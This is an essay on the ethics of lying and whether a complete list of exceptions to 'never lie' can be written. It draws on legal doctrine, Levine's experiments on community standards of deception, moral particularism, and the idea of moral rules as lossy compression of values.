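The fourth item is an exception to an exception, and lawyers then have to say what counts as a position of confidence. At some point the written rules no longer settle the question, and the judge has to rely on custom. A buyer of land may lie about what he plans to do with it, to hide how badly he needs it, if the lie is consistent with "reasonable standards of dealing". To apply that phrase, a judge has to find out which lies people in the trade already tolerate. Alexander and Sherwin conclude that in significant ways these rules follow trade practice instead of shaping it. The system is complete in the weakest sense, since a court always reaches a verdict, but it depends on an open phrase at the end of the list and a judge to interpret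 it.

A lie that these rules permit isn't necessarily morally fine. Courts sometimes leave a lie alone because it is hard to prove, because investigating it would mean prying into a love affair, or because gossip is an easier way to punish it. Alexander and Sherwin think these reasons explain only part of the pattern. Some exceptions seem to exist because the lie is useful. For instance, a developer who needs several neighbouring plots may have to hide his plan so that the last owner doesn't hold out for an enormous price. Alexander and Sherwin also report that people have a good working sense of what the law really forbids. This favours enumerated rules, though hardly anyone can have acquired that sense by reading them.

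### The lies that ordinary people accept

*Community standards of deception* was Emma Levine's attempt to write down the same kind of working sense for everyday conversation. She began by asking people when they thought lying was acceptable and when they would want someone to lie to them. She then wrote short stories that varied one feature at a time, and tested whether the feature changed people's judgement. Her experiments involved hundreds of participants, according to Chicago Booth, the business school where she works. She ended up with eight standards. Most people accepted a lie when the hearer:

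- was emotionally fragile
- was near death
- would be confused by the truth
- would otherwise lose face in public
- needed to concentrate on something important
- had asked about a matter of taste
- had asked about something trivial
- could do nothing about the situation.

In one of the stories, a manager has a list of employees the company will lay off within the next month. An employee on the list drops in on a Friday afternoon and asks for news of the reorganisation. Just under 23 per cent of participants said the manager could lie. The figure was 52 per cent when the story added that the employee was getting married the next day.

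One detail more than doubled support for the lie, so people were not applying "never lie" or "always lie to avoid upsetting someone". But only 52 per cent supported it, so a manager who followed the majority would be telling a lie that nearly half the participants did not endorse. Those participants may have had a good reason, since a couple about to pay for a honeymoon might very much want to know that one of them is losing a job.

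Levine proposed that a single variable, which she called unnecessary harm, underlies all eight standards. The truth causes more unnecessary harm the more it hurts when told and the less it later helps the hearer to learn, grow or change something. This is why it matters whether the colleague asks about his suit the day before his presentation or just as it starts.

She tested the two parts separately. *Lying is sometimes ethical, but honesty is the best policy* (Jensen, Levine and colleagues, 2023) reports how participants judged as outside observers. When the truth would hurt and had no later use, 66.7 per cent thought lying more ethical than telling the truth. When it would hurt but was useful, 89.1 per cent favoured the truth. When it would not hurt, 94.0 per cent favoured it if it was useful and 81.0 per cent if it wasn't. Most observers therefore did not think that pain alone or uselessness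 alone justified a lie, and a third still favoured the truth when both were present.

It would be suspicious if only liars accepted these lies. Levine therefore asked some participants to imagine telling the lie, others to imagine hearing it, and others to judge it from outside. In Chicago Booth's account, a majority in every group endorsed deception when the truth would do considerable immediate harm and have little long-term value. One participant wrote that if a negligent driver killed her dog, she would rather hear that it had died peacefully in its sleep. (She may not have considered that she could do something about a negligent driver.)

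These people judged cases that specified how much harm and good the truth would do, but a real speaker has to estimate both. Jensen and colleagues cite research showing that people tend to overestimate the harm and underestimate the good. A manager could therefore apply Levine's standard sincerely and still lie too often. Hearers seem aware of this danger. Chicago Booth's *When lying helps, and when it hurts* describes experiments by Levine, Matthew Lupoli and Adam Eric Greenberg in which well-meant lies provoked strong resentment. People reacted better when the lie unequivocally benefited them.

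Levine's 2019 working paper listed nine rules rather than eight, based on the same theory of unnecessary harm. The count presumably depends on how finely one divides the cases, since "trivial" and "a matter of taste" could be one rule or two. The theory was more stable than the list, but that does not show that it could replace the list. On Hidden Brain's *When It's Okay to Lie*, Levine said that about 75 per cent of her participants justified deception by reasoning about unnecessary harm.

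Her earlier experiments with Maurice Schweitzer had used money to make the benefit of a lie clear. In the first, Levine and Schweitzer told 215 people about a two-player game. The Sender learns that a random number is 4 and reports a number to the Receiver, who knows nothing else and usually believes the report. If the Receiver then picks 4, the Sender gets $2 and the Receiver gets nothing. If the Receiver picks any other number, the Sender gets $1.75 and the Receiver gets $1. A Sender who lies therefore gives up 25 cents to give the Receiver $1. Participants judged this Sender more moral than one who told the truth and kept the $2.

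Chance partly determined the payments in the second experiment, so a Sender could mean well and do harm, or the reverse. Intentions strongly affected how participants judged the Sender, while outcomes made no difference. Jensen and colleagues report average ratings, on a seven-point scale, of 5.59 for a helpful truth, 4.80 for a helpful lie, 4.31 for a harmful truth and 3.16 for a harmful lie. They think the low rating for harmful lies helps explain why people value a policy of simply telling the truth.

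In the third experiment, participants judged it immoral to tell lies that neither helped nor hurt the other player. This makes the standard about trivial matters look incomplete. A trivial subject may reduce the harm of a lie, but people still seem to want the lie to benefit someone.

A rule permitting helpful lies would also damage one kind of trust. *Prosocial Lies* (Levine and Schweitzer, 2015) reports four further studies that measured trust after such lies. People passed more money to someone who had told a helpful lie, which shows trust in that person's good will. But in a game where players had to decide whether to rely on someone's word or check it, helpful lies reduced trust in the liar's honesty.

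### The lists and the six cases

The table applies four of the lists to the test cases. Some entries are inferences, because Johnson gave no opinion on dementia care and Levine's standards were not written for board games. Ross has no column because his list alone does not decide cases.

| Case | Johnson | Mill | American law in 2003 | Levine's standards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murderer at the door | Lie | Lie | No liability | Not covered |
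| Dying woman and her doctor | Truth | Lie if the news would do great harm | Doctor has a strict duty to disclose | Lie |
| Colleague's suit | Truth | Truth | No liability | Lie if he cannot change |
| False promise of support in Diplomacy | Unclear | Unclear | No liability | Not covered |
| Dismissed job applicant | Truth | Truth | Forbidden on paper, seldom enforced | Not covered |
| Widow with dementia | Probably truth | Lie if nothing else will spare her | Probably no liability | Lie |

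Levine's list omits the lie told to a murderer, although a lie that saves an innocent life is the exception MacIntyre heard most often. The omission is understandable because her standards concern lies that spare the hearer, and a lie to a murderer is meant to protect someone else. Her standards also don't cover the job applicant, who is lying for her own benefit. They cover the widow well, because the truth would confuse her and she can do nothing about her husband's death.

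Mill's list covers nearly the opposite cases. It includes murderers and grave illness but excludes small kindnesses, since an embarrassing suit is not a great evil. Simply adding Levine's entries to Mill's would not produce a fuller list, because the two conflict over the suit and neither has a rule for deciding which entry takes priority.

The legal rules give an answer in all six cases, but for the householder "no liability" means only that the murderer can't sue him. They give more guidance on the doctor, because doctors, like lawyers and trustees, owe their clients a stricter duty than ordinary traders do and must disclose what a seller could keep to himself. None of the three other lists makes the speaker's job matter in this way. Johnson's rules for answering the murderer and the sick man, for example, are the same for a physician as for a passer-by.

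The dying woman is a harder case for Levine's list than the table suggests. The "near death" standard seems to permit the lie, but in Levine's later studies of bad prognoses, which she described on Hidden Brain, doctors and patients both thought honesty was the most ethical response. Perhaps a prognosis is still useful to someone who has months to make a will and see her children, but not to someone who has an hour. If so, the standard needs to define how near death the person must be.

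### Why the lists keep growing

New situations are one cause. Johnson could not have written an entry about genetic tests, which did not yet exist. Suppose a legislature forbids employers to ask applicants whether they have a genetic risk of disease. Applicants without the risk will volunteer their results, and employers will infer that anyone who keeps quiet has it. Alexander and Sherwin describe an argument from game theory that the ban can protect privacy only if applicants are also free to lie, since employers would then have no reason to believe the volunteers. This argument is a serious case for a new exception, whether or not a legislature should accept it.

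A list can also grow when nothing new has happened, because its words are vague. Mill's "great" evil, Levine's "trivial" matters and the lawyers' "reasonable standards of dealing" all need interpretation, and each interpretation tends to become another rule. The four steps about the $10,000 goods developed this way. Cardinal Newman, quoted by MacIntyre, said that the Christian writers who permitted some untruths all required a reason that was "extreme, rare, great, or at least special". Those four words set very different thresholds. A hospital could stop the growth by fixing a number, say by allowing comforting lies only in the last two days of life. That rule would be clear, but it would wrongly forbid comforting lies to some patients three days before their death.

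Adding detail to a list does not help people who disagree about values. Johnson and Mill both considered bad news and a gravely ill person, and their disagreement did not depend on missing facts or the definition of "ill". Levine's participants all read the same story about the manager and the wedding, and they divided almost evenly. When such people have to share a list, each side asks for qualifications, such as "unless the patient has asked for the truth", and the list gets longer without bringing them closer to agreement.

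In Levine's studies, doctors and patients disagreed about what a doctor should do if they aren't going to tell the whole truth. Doctors thought it more acceptable to say nothing than to give false hope, while patients preferred false hope. A hospital that wanted a written rule would have to side with one group, and drafting the rule more carefully wouldn't show which group was right.

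## Whether a list of exceptions can be completed

Johnson, Mill and the American courts all left their lists unfinished, but perhaps they just stopped too early. Moral particularists, who deny that general principles are fundamental to morality, doubt that anyone could finish such a list. Applied to lying, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Every rule about lying that anyone has proposed has met a counterexample.
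2. Whenever people amended the rule to deal with the counterexample, the amended rule met another.
3. What any feature of a lie counts for depends on the other features of the situation.
4. No finite list can fix all of these dependencies.
5. So no finite list of rules and exceptions gives the right verdict in every case.

"Never lie" gives a verdict in every case. Anyone who accepts all of Kant's verdicts will say that the rule has no counterexamples and so needs no list of exceptions. The argument about completing such a list is for people who reject at least one of those verdicts.

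### Amending the rule one case at a time

Most people think the householder should lie to the murderer. If they are right, "never lie" needs an exception. The table shows what happens when someone keeps adding clauses for new cases. Each row adds one clause to those above it.

| Rule | What it gets wrong |
|---|---|
| Never lie | It forbids the householder's lie to the murderer |
| ... except to stop someone from killing an innocent person | It forbids a false promise of support in Diplomacy, though everyone agreed to play a game with such promises in it |
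| ... or to win a game that allows lying | It permits a player to win a truce with a false story about a sick child |
| ... but not if the lie is about life outside the game | It forbids a player to say she is too tired to follow the board, which her friends treat as an ordinary bluff |
| ... unless the other players expect lies of that sort | It permits a player who always invents family tragedies to go on inventing them, since by now everybody expects it |

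The finished rule has an exception to an exception to an exception, and it still covers only killers and games. Its author could replace "expect" with "have agreed to", but she would then have to decide what a newcomer agreed to when he sat down without knowing the table's customs.

The clause about killers may also need an exception for negotiations. Suppose a police negotiator promises a hostage-taker safe passage but plans to arrest him at the door. The lie may save the hostage. But if negotiators lie whenever a life is at stake, the next hostage-taker will have no reason to believe them.

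The later cases are less convincing than the earlier ones. Nearly everyone would lie to the murderer, but sensible players could disagree about whether pretending to be tired is fair play. After enough amendments, the author can't be sure whether she has found a counterexample or just a case people disagree about.

### Dancy on how reasons depend on context

The philosopher Jonathan Dancy thinks the amendments go on because a feature that counts against an act in one case may be irrelevant in another, or even count in the act's favour. This view is called holism about reasons. His example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* is a reason for belief. If something looks red, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But for someone who has taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, it is a reason to believe the thing is blue. Dancy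 sees no reason why moral reasons should work differently from other reasons.

He separates a reason from the circumstances that affect it. If the reason against a statement is that it would be a lie, circumstances can affect this reason in four ways:

- A *defeater* switches the reason off, as the card game Bluffing does on Tsu's account.
- An *enabler* has to be present for the reason to count. A patient who asks about her test results relies on her doctor to be sincere. If lying is wrong because it betrays such reliance, then the reliance is an enabler, and without it the fact that his answer was a lie would not count against it.
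- An *intensifier* makes the reason stronger. The reason not to lie to the patient is stronger if this doctor is the only person who has seen her results.
- An *attenuator* makes the reason weaker. It is wrong to lie about the time of the next bus to someone standing in front of the timetable, but less wrong than if he had no way to check.

A fact that usually counts against making a statement can also count in favor of it. In the board game Diplomacy, the fact that a promise will deceive the player of France may be the reason to make it.

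Väyrynen's *Moral Generalism and Moral Particularism* describes how some philosophers reject holism by putting the circumstances into the reason itself. The full reason against the doctor's lie might be that it is a lie, told in earnest, to someone who relies on him and has not agreed to be deceived. This reason might well count against a statement wherever it is present, but someone still has to write out all the conditions, so the list is no shorter. Väyrynen also describes a related suggestion, that the invariable reason against most lies is that they are dishonest. This doesn't shorten the list either, if honesty means not lying where one ought not to.

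McKeever and Ridge (2007), in *Turning on Default Reasons*, argue that even the distinction between enablers and defeaters is only a matter of description. One can say that the game defeats the reason against lying or that the absence of a game enables that reason, but a list needs an entry about games either way.

Dancy also claims, as quoted by McKeever and Ridge, that there is "no limit to the number of properties" that can sometimes be important. This claim matters more for the length of the list. Margaret Little, another particularist, suggests that even the colour of a shoelace or the day of the week could matter morally, given the right story.

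A false report that the office has flooded is a joke on the first of April but a serious nuisance on the second. The date matters here only because of a shared custom, so the list needs an entry about customs, not one for every day of the year. McKeever and Ridge point out that even a utilitarian can allow shoelace colour to matter indirectly, through its effects. Dancy's claim threatens the list only if an unlimited number of features matter directly, and the usual examples don't show that they do.

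Unlimited holism also has an awkward consequence that Little and her fellow particularist Mark Lance noticed themselves: if any feature can count either way, lying seems no more closely connected to wrongness than telling the truth is. Dancy answers that some reasons "arrive switched on", while others need an enabler in the context to switch them on. McKeever and Ridge reply that this answer relies on the distinction between enablers and defeaters, which they reject. They think it is simpler to accept that only some kinds of feature can be moral reasons in their own right. Most people are quite sure that lying matters in a way that shoelaces don't, which is some evidence that McKeever and Ridge are right.

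### McDowell on what a virtuous person knows

McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*, came to a similar conclusion by thinking about character. A kind person, he said, can reliably tell when a situation calls for kindness. He thought it quite implausible that anyone could write down her moral outlook, or any reasonably adult one, as a set of general principles from which to deduce what to do in each case. However subtly such a code was written, applying it mechanically would sooner or later give an answer that seemed wrong even to its author.

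Even a virtuous person who tried to put her outlook into words could offer only rough generalisations, and examples followed by "and so on", and her hearer would have to grasp the rest. If McDowell is right, the "etc." that MacIntyre heard at the end of the American rule against lying may not stand for anything people could have spelled out by trying harder.

One objection is that a person who judges lies consistently must be following some formula, even if she can't state it. McDowell answered with an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein. A pupil learns to add 2 and correctly writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on up to 1000. Then he writes 1004 and 1008, and insists that he is doing the same thing as before. His earlier answers didn't rule this out, because any finite series of answers can be continued in more than one way.

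McDowell concluded that people's judgements agree because they share a sense of what counts as going on in the same way. They need this sense even when they have a formula, so he thought it was prejudice to insist that judgement without a formula can't really be consistent.

McDowell also denied that anyone can rank moral concerns in advance. Someone who misses a good party to comfort a friend may have several concerns that bear on the decision, and she is virtuous because she sees that the friend's trouble is what matters here. McDowell would expect Johnson's ranking, for instance, to fail in some case involving a murderer or a patient.

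The example of the pupil answers the objection, but it does not show that lying has no formula. "Add 2" is about as short and complete as a rule can be, yet following it takes a shared sense of how to go on as much as any moral judgement does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly notes that if the argument applies wherever people reason or use concepts, it does not set morality apart. Kantians could "sleep easily" if Kant's basic principle were no worse off than a basic rule of logic.

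McDowell's comparison of moral judgement with perception doesn't rule out a formula either. People can often see at once that a sentence is ungrammatical, though grammar may well have rules. McDowell also says that nobody can codify morality. Apart from Aristotle's authority, his direct support for this is that codes keep running into unforeseen cases, which is the same evidence as the record of counterexamples.

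### What the counterexamples prove

This record is inductive evidence, and it shows that no list has succeeded yet. In *Particular Reasons*, Berker (2007) grants that someone might have a "sneaking suspicion" that there are no true moral principles, and might bet that nobody will ever find one, but says that this is a long way from establishing that none exist.

The failure of short lists of exceptions is also weak evidence about whether a long one could succeed. Mill wrote down one exception and Johnson gave one in conversation, so it is hardly surprising that their lists were incomplete. Few people have seriously tried to write a long moral list about lying. Lawyers are almost the only people who have worked on a long list for centuries, and they were deciding which lies the courts should punish or remedy, not which lies are wrong.

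Holism might seem to turn the suspicion into a proof. Dancy admits that he has sometimes been "rash enough" to claim that holism makes moral principles impossible. But Schroeder (2007), in *A Matter of Principle*, points out that holism is obviously consistent with exceptionless rules. A rule only has to divide the possible cases into those where a feature counts against an act, those where it counts for the act and those where it doesn't count. For example:

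*The fact that a statement is a lie counts against it, unless everyone affected has freely agreed to a game in which such lies are moves. In that case it counts for nothing.*

If this rule were true, how a lie counts morally would depend on context, as holists say, yet the rule would have no exceptions. Väyrynen (2006), in *Moral Generalism*, and McKeever and Ridge also argue that holism leaves room for principles. Context can follow a regular pattern when it changes how a lie counts.

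Writing such a rule in full is harder. Väyrynen's survey of the debate gives the example of a principle that the fact that someone promised to do something is always a reason to do it, provided that the promise was informed and uncoerced, that it requires nothing immoral, that the person who received it has not cancelled it, and "__". The blank stands for every other condition that matters. The generalist's principle therefore ends much as the American rule against lying does, and the question is whether anyone could fill in the blank.

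Dancy later held that, if holism is true, it would be a "cosmic accident" for the exceptions to fit a rule. But whether it would be an accident depends on why lying is wrong. If lying is wrong because it betrays trust, for instance, we would expect lies that betray nobody's trust to be exceptions, and it would be no accident if they formed a pattern.

### Must a wise person have a finite checklist?

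McKeever and Ridge think that the list of exceptions must be finite, because otherwise nobody could reliably judge new cases. Leibowitz (2014), in *Explaining Moral Knowledge*, sets out the argument from their 2006 book, *Principled Ethics*. They start from practical wisdom, the ability to tell what is right in a wide range of situations, including strange ones. In one example, Wanda, who has this ability, visits an entirely alien culture. Once she knows all the non-moral facts about it, she should be able to tell which of its practices are right.

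To do this reliably, Wanda must notice every reason present and everything that might defeat one. If an unlimited number of things could matter, she could never finish checking. McKeever and Ridge conclude that she already knows, and can state, every kind of consideration that might be relevant. They take this knowledge to amount to "a finite and manageable set" of exceptionless principles.

To judge a lie, Wanda would work through several lists. She would look first for reasons, such as that the statement is a lie and that it would spare someone pain. She would then check for defeaters, such as the lie being part of a game, and for anything that defeats the defeater, such as a player never having understood the rules. After adjusting for intensifiers and attenuators, she would apply a principle for balancing the remaining reasons.

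If someone like Wanda exists, then the complete list of exceptions exists too, and she could dictate it. Nobody has done so, which is a little odd if there are such people. McKeever and Ridge could reply that nobody is perfectly wise, but the argument would then depend on an ability that no actual person has.

Schroeder doubts that anyone needs to grant them so much wisdom. People who believe in moral knowledge have to accept that someone sometimes knows that a lie is wrong, but not that anyone could judge correctly in any new circumstances whatsoever. But he thinks McKeever and Ridge make a better case when they discuss how people judge events in fiction, which may be far from anything the reader has lived through.

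McKeever and Ridge had also argued for a weaker conclusion, that some principles hold at least "other things being equal". People make moral judgements from limited information, and McKeever and Ridge said this is justified only if there are such principles. Schroeder compares this with ordinary induction. Someone who has seen 100 swans, all white, may be justified in concluding that all swans are white, but it is far from clear that this requires a true principle linking those swans to the rest.

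His most damaging objection is about reasons for belief. McKeever and Ridge accept that anything can be evidence for anything, and that just about anything can defeat that evidence. Yet someone can still know that a tomato is red without considering every drug, lamp and trick mirror that might have fooled her. In the same way, a doctor could know that she should not lie to this patient without a list of all the circumstances in which she should lie.

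Leibowitz adds that the checklist makes moral knowledge all or nothing. A person who lacked one item could not be sure of any verdict, so it is hard to see how children could learn right from wrong gradually. He suggests that judgement may be more like riding a motorcycle off-road. A skilled rider can handle slightly different ground. On very different ground she probably learns faster than a beginner, but nobody expects her to manage every surface immediately. He imagines Wendy, who judges as well as Wanda in familiar and fairly familiar places but cannot form any moral judgement in a radically alien one. It would be strange to deny that Wendy is wise, even though she may not have a complete list.

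These objections show that reliable judgement is poor evidence that the relevant considerations are finite, but they don't show that the considerations are infinite. Some philosophers make a separate argument that the way people learn moral concepts shows there is a pattern to learn.

### Berker's problem for the particularists

Particularists hold that what counts as a reason varies with context, and that no finite formula describes how the reasons in a case combine into a verdict. Berker argues that anyone who believes both claims cannot explain what a reason is.

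One might explain a reason against lying as something that would make a lie wrong if nothing else mattered. If a lie would be wrong under that condition, this is true of every lie, whatever its actual circumstances. Being a lie would then be a reason against a statement in every context, which holists deny.

It seems more promising to say that a reason against an act pushes the verdict towards "wrong". This makes sense if reasons add up. Suppose the lie about the colleague's suit scores −3 for being a lie and +2 for sparing him embarrassment, and telling the truth scores 0. The lie totals −1, so we should tell him the truth.

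Suppose instead that reasons combine by another of Berker's formulas, which squares the first number before adding the second. The lie now totals 9 + 2 = 11, so it becomes the right thing to do. Replacing the −3 with −5 would raise the total to 25 + 2 = 27 and make the lie better still, so it no longer makes sense to call the negative number a reason *against* lying. If nobody can state how reasons combine, particularists need some other way of knowing that reasons don't combine like this.

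A particularist could insist that reasons for an act always strengthen the case for it and reasons against it always weaken that case, though no formula gives the amount. Berker compares this to claiming that no finite formula gives a number's endless decimal digits, but that a 1 never directly follows a 0 among them. Such numbers exist, so the position is consistent. One can still ask how anyone could know this much about how reasons combine and be sure that nobody could ever know the rest.

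Berker suggests that particularists might do better to stop talking about separate reasons and say that only the whole situation makes a lie right or wrong. But they would then have to give up their main argument against principles, which starts from how reasons behave. Berker has shown that it is hard to use holism about reasons to prove that no complete list of exceptions could exist, though he has not shown that such a list does exist.

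### How long a finite list could be

Even if McKeever and Ridge are right that only a limited number of features matter, the list might still be too long to write. Suppose the right answer depends on 20 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the hearer asked, whether she is dying, whether she could act on the truth, whether a life is at risk and whether the lie is part of a game. Each question doubles the number of combinations, so there are 2^20 = 1,048,576. A committee that settled one combination a minute, for eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would need almost nine years. With 30 questions, there would be 1,073,741,824 combinations, and the committee would need almost nine thousand years.

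The committee could work much faster if the features followed a regular pattern. If each one always counted for the same amount, 20 numbers and a rule for adding them would cover every combination. If any two features could also affect each other, the committee would need another 190 numbers, one for each pair, making 210 in all. This would already be a kind of holism, and the numbers would fit on a few pages. The committee would have to go through all 1,048,576 combinations separately only if it could learn nothing about any combination from the others.

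The evidence so far points to something in between. Most observers in the study by Jensen, Levine and colleagues approved of a lie only when the truth would be both hurtful and useless, so their approval depended on two features together. The last rule in the table above depends on at least three: whether there is a game, whether the lie is about something outside it, and what the other players expect. But many of the features are matters of degree. A patient can be an hour or several months from death, and the difference may matter.

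A complete list of exceptions could be impossible in principle or only in practice. It would be impossible in principle if every finite list gave the wrong verdict in some possible situation. The philosopher Richard Holton thinks that a principle explains each moral truth but that no finite set of principles explains them all. He may be right, but none of the arguments above proves it. Väyrynen points out that a genuine principle has to cover even acts that nobody has performed, and a person deciding whether to lie needs to know the verdict beforehand. A list of verdicts on all the lies people ever tell would therefore not be enough, although it would be finite.

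A complete list is much more likely to be impossible in practice. It might take too long to write, or be too long to consult while a murderer waits at the door. It would also be hard to know that the list was complete. A hundred years without a counterexample would be encouraging, but that too would be inductive evidence, and someone might think of a new case the next day.

A list of exceptions is more likely to be complete where people can decide for themselves what is permitted. Before a game of Diplomacy, the players can agree that any lie about the game is fair and that any lie about life outside it is not. A player who then pretends to be tired is in the wrong, because she agreed to the rule. Hospital staff, however, can't make it right to lie to a dying woman by agreeing among themselves that it is.

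## Moral rules as lossy compression of values

If a complete list of exceptions would be too long to write or use, people need a shorter rule. Some writers think this shortening is also why every such rule fails in some cases. In *The Ethics Mismatch*, the blogger dmicz describes principles such as "don't lie" as shortcuts for judging long-term consequences, and calls them "a lossy form of compression". On this view, a rule summarises the values behind it, and the exceptions are details the summary leaves out.

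### Length and error

Compressing a description means replacing it with a shorter one. The compression is lossless if someone could recover the original exactly. For example, "write 01 five hundred times" replaces a thousand digits without losing any. *The evolution of lossy compression* (2015) defines compression as lossy if nobody can completely reconstruct the original. A photograph saved as a much smaller file may look the same at a glance, but some of the detail is permanently lost.

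The Kolmogorov complexity of something is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A thousand digits with no pattern have no exact description much shorter than the digits themselves, so any short description of them will contain errors.

Rate-distortion theory, which the mathematician Claude Shannon founded, studies this trade. *An information-theoretic account of semantic interference in word production* (2020) explains it with a picture that one person sends to another. The *rate* is how much information the sender can transmit, and the *distortion* is how much the received picture differs from the original. *On Rate-Distortion Theory in Capacity-Limited Cognition & Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the formal version. Let X be the original, Z the compressed version, and d(X, Z) the cost of using Z in place of X. The lowest rate that keeps the average cost down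 to D is

R(D) = min I(X; Z), subject to E[d(X, Z)] ≤ D

where I(X; Z) is the number of bits of information that Z gives about X, and E is the average over everything that might need compressing.

Researchers have applied the theory to decisions by treating a policy as a channel from situations to acts. "Never lie" then has a rate of zero, since the act is always the same and gives no information about the situation. But even a perfect policy on lying needs at most one bit per decision, however many exceptions it has, because the only options are to lie or not to lie. The argument about moral rules therefore has to be about description length, which is how many words it takes to state a rule and its exceptions. It can still use the theory's idea of judging a rule by how bad its errors are on average.

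### The argument from compression

Applied to lying, the argument has four steps:

1. In each situation, a person's values settle whether a lie would be right.
2. A rule that people can learn and use is much shorter than the full set of these verdicts.
3. So the rule gives the wrong verdict in some situations.
4. Each clause added to the rule removes some of the errors, but never all of them.

A calculation by dmicz illustrates how the rule against bargaining with criminals might summarise distant consequences. A serial killer offers to stop if the police publicly agree not to prosecute him, which would save ten lives. dmicz supposes that 200 other dangerous offenders each have a 0.5 per cent chance per year of trying the same trick and murdering five people. After some adjustment for growth and discounting, dmicz estimates that accepting the offer would lead to about 91 further deaths over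 twenty years, so the police should refuse.

According to dmicz, this conclusion still holds if the imitation rate, the number of offenders and the growth rate are halved and the discount rate is doubled. But with all four changes together, the formula gives only about 14 deaths. If each imitator then killed three people instead of five, taking the deal would save lives overall. The rule might well summarise long-run consequences, but confirming this would require real figures.

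Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026) developed a more formal version of the idea in *Bounded Morality*. They define the best choice as the one that produces the most welfare over all future time, with later welfare counting for less. Nobody can calculate this, so people simplify by treating several individuals as one group and by looking only a certain number of steps ahead. The welfare lost by simplifying, which they call regret, is the difference between what the best choice would have produced and what the actual choice produces.

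In their example, a social network has two extremists, two moderates and one person who connects them. A moderator can punish the extremists alone or punish the connector as well. Punishing all three looks better to a moderator who looks only two steps ahead, but it causes a backlash, and punishing only the extremists is better in the long run. Even a moderator who foresees the backlash will choose badly if her categories lump the connector with the extremists, because she then has to treat all three alike. Her values are correct, and the error comes entirely from the grouping. "Never lie" puts all lies in one category, so a person who follows it must treat a lie to a murderer like a lie to a customer.

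Scholars disagree about what moral rules compress. Kanwal and colleagues say it is welfare. *Resource-rational contractualism* treats rules as approximations of the agreements people would reach if they had time to negotiate everything. *What do moral rules mean?* similarly describes a rule as a summary of what rational people would agree to.

Alexander and Sherwin (1994) argue in *The deceptive nature of rules* that rules of all kinds are overgeneralisations, often deliberate ones, and that people who make rules seldom admit this to those expected to follow them. They conclude that rule-makers in a sense "lie" to rule-followers. A parent who tells a child that lying is always wrong, but doesn't believe it, would be breaking that rule by teaching it.

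### A worked example

This example is invented, and its numbers have no authority. Suppose that four yes-or-no features settle whether a lie is right:

- **H**: the lie averts grave harm (6 points in favour)
- **C**: the hearer has consented to deception (4 points in favour)
- **U**: the hearer could use the truth (2 points against)
- **S**: the lie serves the speaker (4 points against)

There is also 1 point against every lie, simply for being a lie. Each letter equals 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is absent, and lying is right when

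6H + 4C − 1 − 2U − 4S > 0

The householder's lie scores 6 − 1 − 2 = 3 and is right, because it averts a murder, even though the murderer could certainly use the truth. The dismissed job applicant's lie scores −1 − 2 − 4 = −7 and is wrong. A kind lie about the suit, told to a colleague who has nothing else to wear, scores −1, so telling him the truth is narrowly better.

Four features make 16 possible cases, and lying is right in 9 of them. The table shows what happens as the rule gains exceptions. The last column adds up the scores in the misjudged cases, ignoring minus signs, as a rough measure of how serious the mistakes are.

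| Rule | Cases misjudged | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| Never lie | 9 | 37 |
| ... except to avert grave harm | 3 | 5 |
| ... or when the hearer has consented and the lie does not serve the speaker | 1 | 1 |
| ... but not when the hearer could use the truth, has not consented, and the lie serves the speaker | 0 | 0 |

The second clause covers a patient who asked her doctor in advance to keep bad news from her. She could use the truth, but her consent brings the score to 4 − 1 − 2 = 1. The last clause covers someone like a surgeon who has injured a patient by mistake. The news might endanger her life, but she could use it to get treatment, and hiding it would protect the surgeon's career. The score is 6 − 1 − 2 − 4 = −1, so he must tell her.

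The list is now complete, so the fourth step of the argument is false here. If the relevant features are few and fixed, a patient author can remove every error.

Now suppose a fifth feature matters, and a lie loses 4 points if the speaker represents an institution that many people rely on. There are now 32 cases, and the finished list gets 5 of them wrong, each time by permitting a lie it should forbid. In one, a police negotiator falsely promises a hostage-taker safe passage. The lie averts grave harm, but the hostage-taker could use the truth and the negotiator speaks for the police, so the score is 6 − 1 − 2 − 4 = −1.

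Repairing the list would require a separate rule for representatives, while the formula needs only one more number. Under that rule, representatives may lie only to avert grave harm, and only if the truth would be useless to the hearer and the lie does not serve the speaker. If the hearer has consented, only one of the last two conditions has to hold.

### Why the number of errors can mislead

"Never lie" misjudges 9 of the original 16 cases and "always lie" misjudges the other 7, so always lying is the better policy by number of errors.

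This absurd result comes from treating all 16 cases as equally common. Most conversation happens when no grave harm threatens and nobody has agreed to be deceived, and lying is wrong in all four of those cases. If they make up 98 of every 100 occasions, "never lie" gives the wrong answer at most 2 times in 100, while "always lie" does so at least 98 times.

The two remaining occasions may still matter more than the other 98, since one of them could be the murderer's visit. The average cost of a rule is

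Σ p(c) × cost(c)

where p(c) is how often case c comes up and cost(c) is how bad it is to misjudge it. A rule that costs 1 point on fifty occasions a year does less damage than one that costs 200 points on a single occasion. The first exception in the table removes 6 of the 9 errors but 32 of the 37 points lost, so it is worth more than the count of errors suggests.

People seem to take the stakes into account. *Resource-rational moral judgment* reports an experiment with two moral dilemmas in which raising the stakes led more people to set aside a general rule and put more effort into reasoning. This is a sensible way to use a lossy rule, as long as people can tell when the stakes are high.

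How often a case comes up also differs from person to person. A nurse on a dementia ward may hear the widow's question every day, while a bank clerk may never hear it. The two could have the same values and still need different short rules, because each should use her few clauses for the cases she meets. Kanwal and colleagues similarly argue that people with the same values can disagree because they simplify in different ways. This may be why Johnson and Mill, who both based truthfulness on trust, disagreed about lying to the sick, but we can't tell from their verdicts alone.

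### Must a shorter rule lose anything?

The third step of the argument does not follow from the first two. A short description can be exact if what it describes has a pattern, like the thousand digits that repeat 01. So the argument needs another premise about how the verdicts are arranged.

Supervenience guarantees that a complete table of verdicts exists, but it leaves open whether anything shorter would give the same verdicts. It can also help someone notice that a list has left out a feature. The householder and the negotiator both lie to a hearer who could use the truth, and both do so to avert grave harm, yet by the revised formula only the householder is right. Some non-moral fact must distinguish the two cases, and the author of the list can look for it.

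Most possible tables can't be shortened much. There are 2^16 = 65,536 ways to assign "lie" or "don't lie" to 16 cases, and only 1,882 of them can be produced by a formula that adds up weights, like the one above. Even if any kind of description is allowed, fewer than one in 500 tables of a given size can be shortened by ten or more binary digits. The right verdicts about lying aren't random, since lies that save lives are right far more often than lies told to steal pensions. If they were random, any rule short enough to use would often be wrong.

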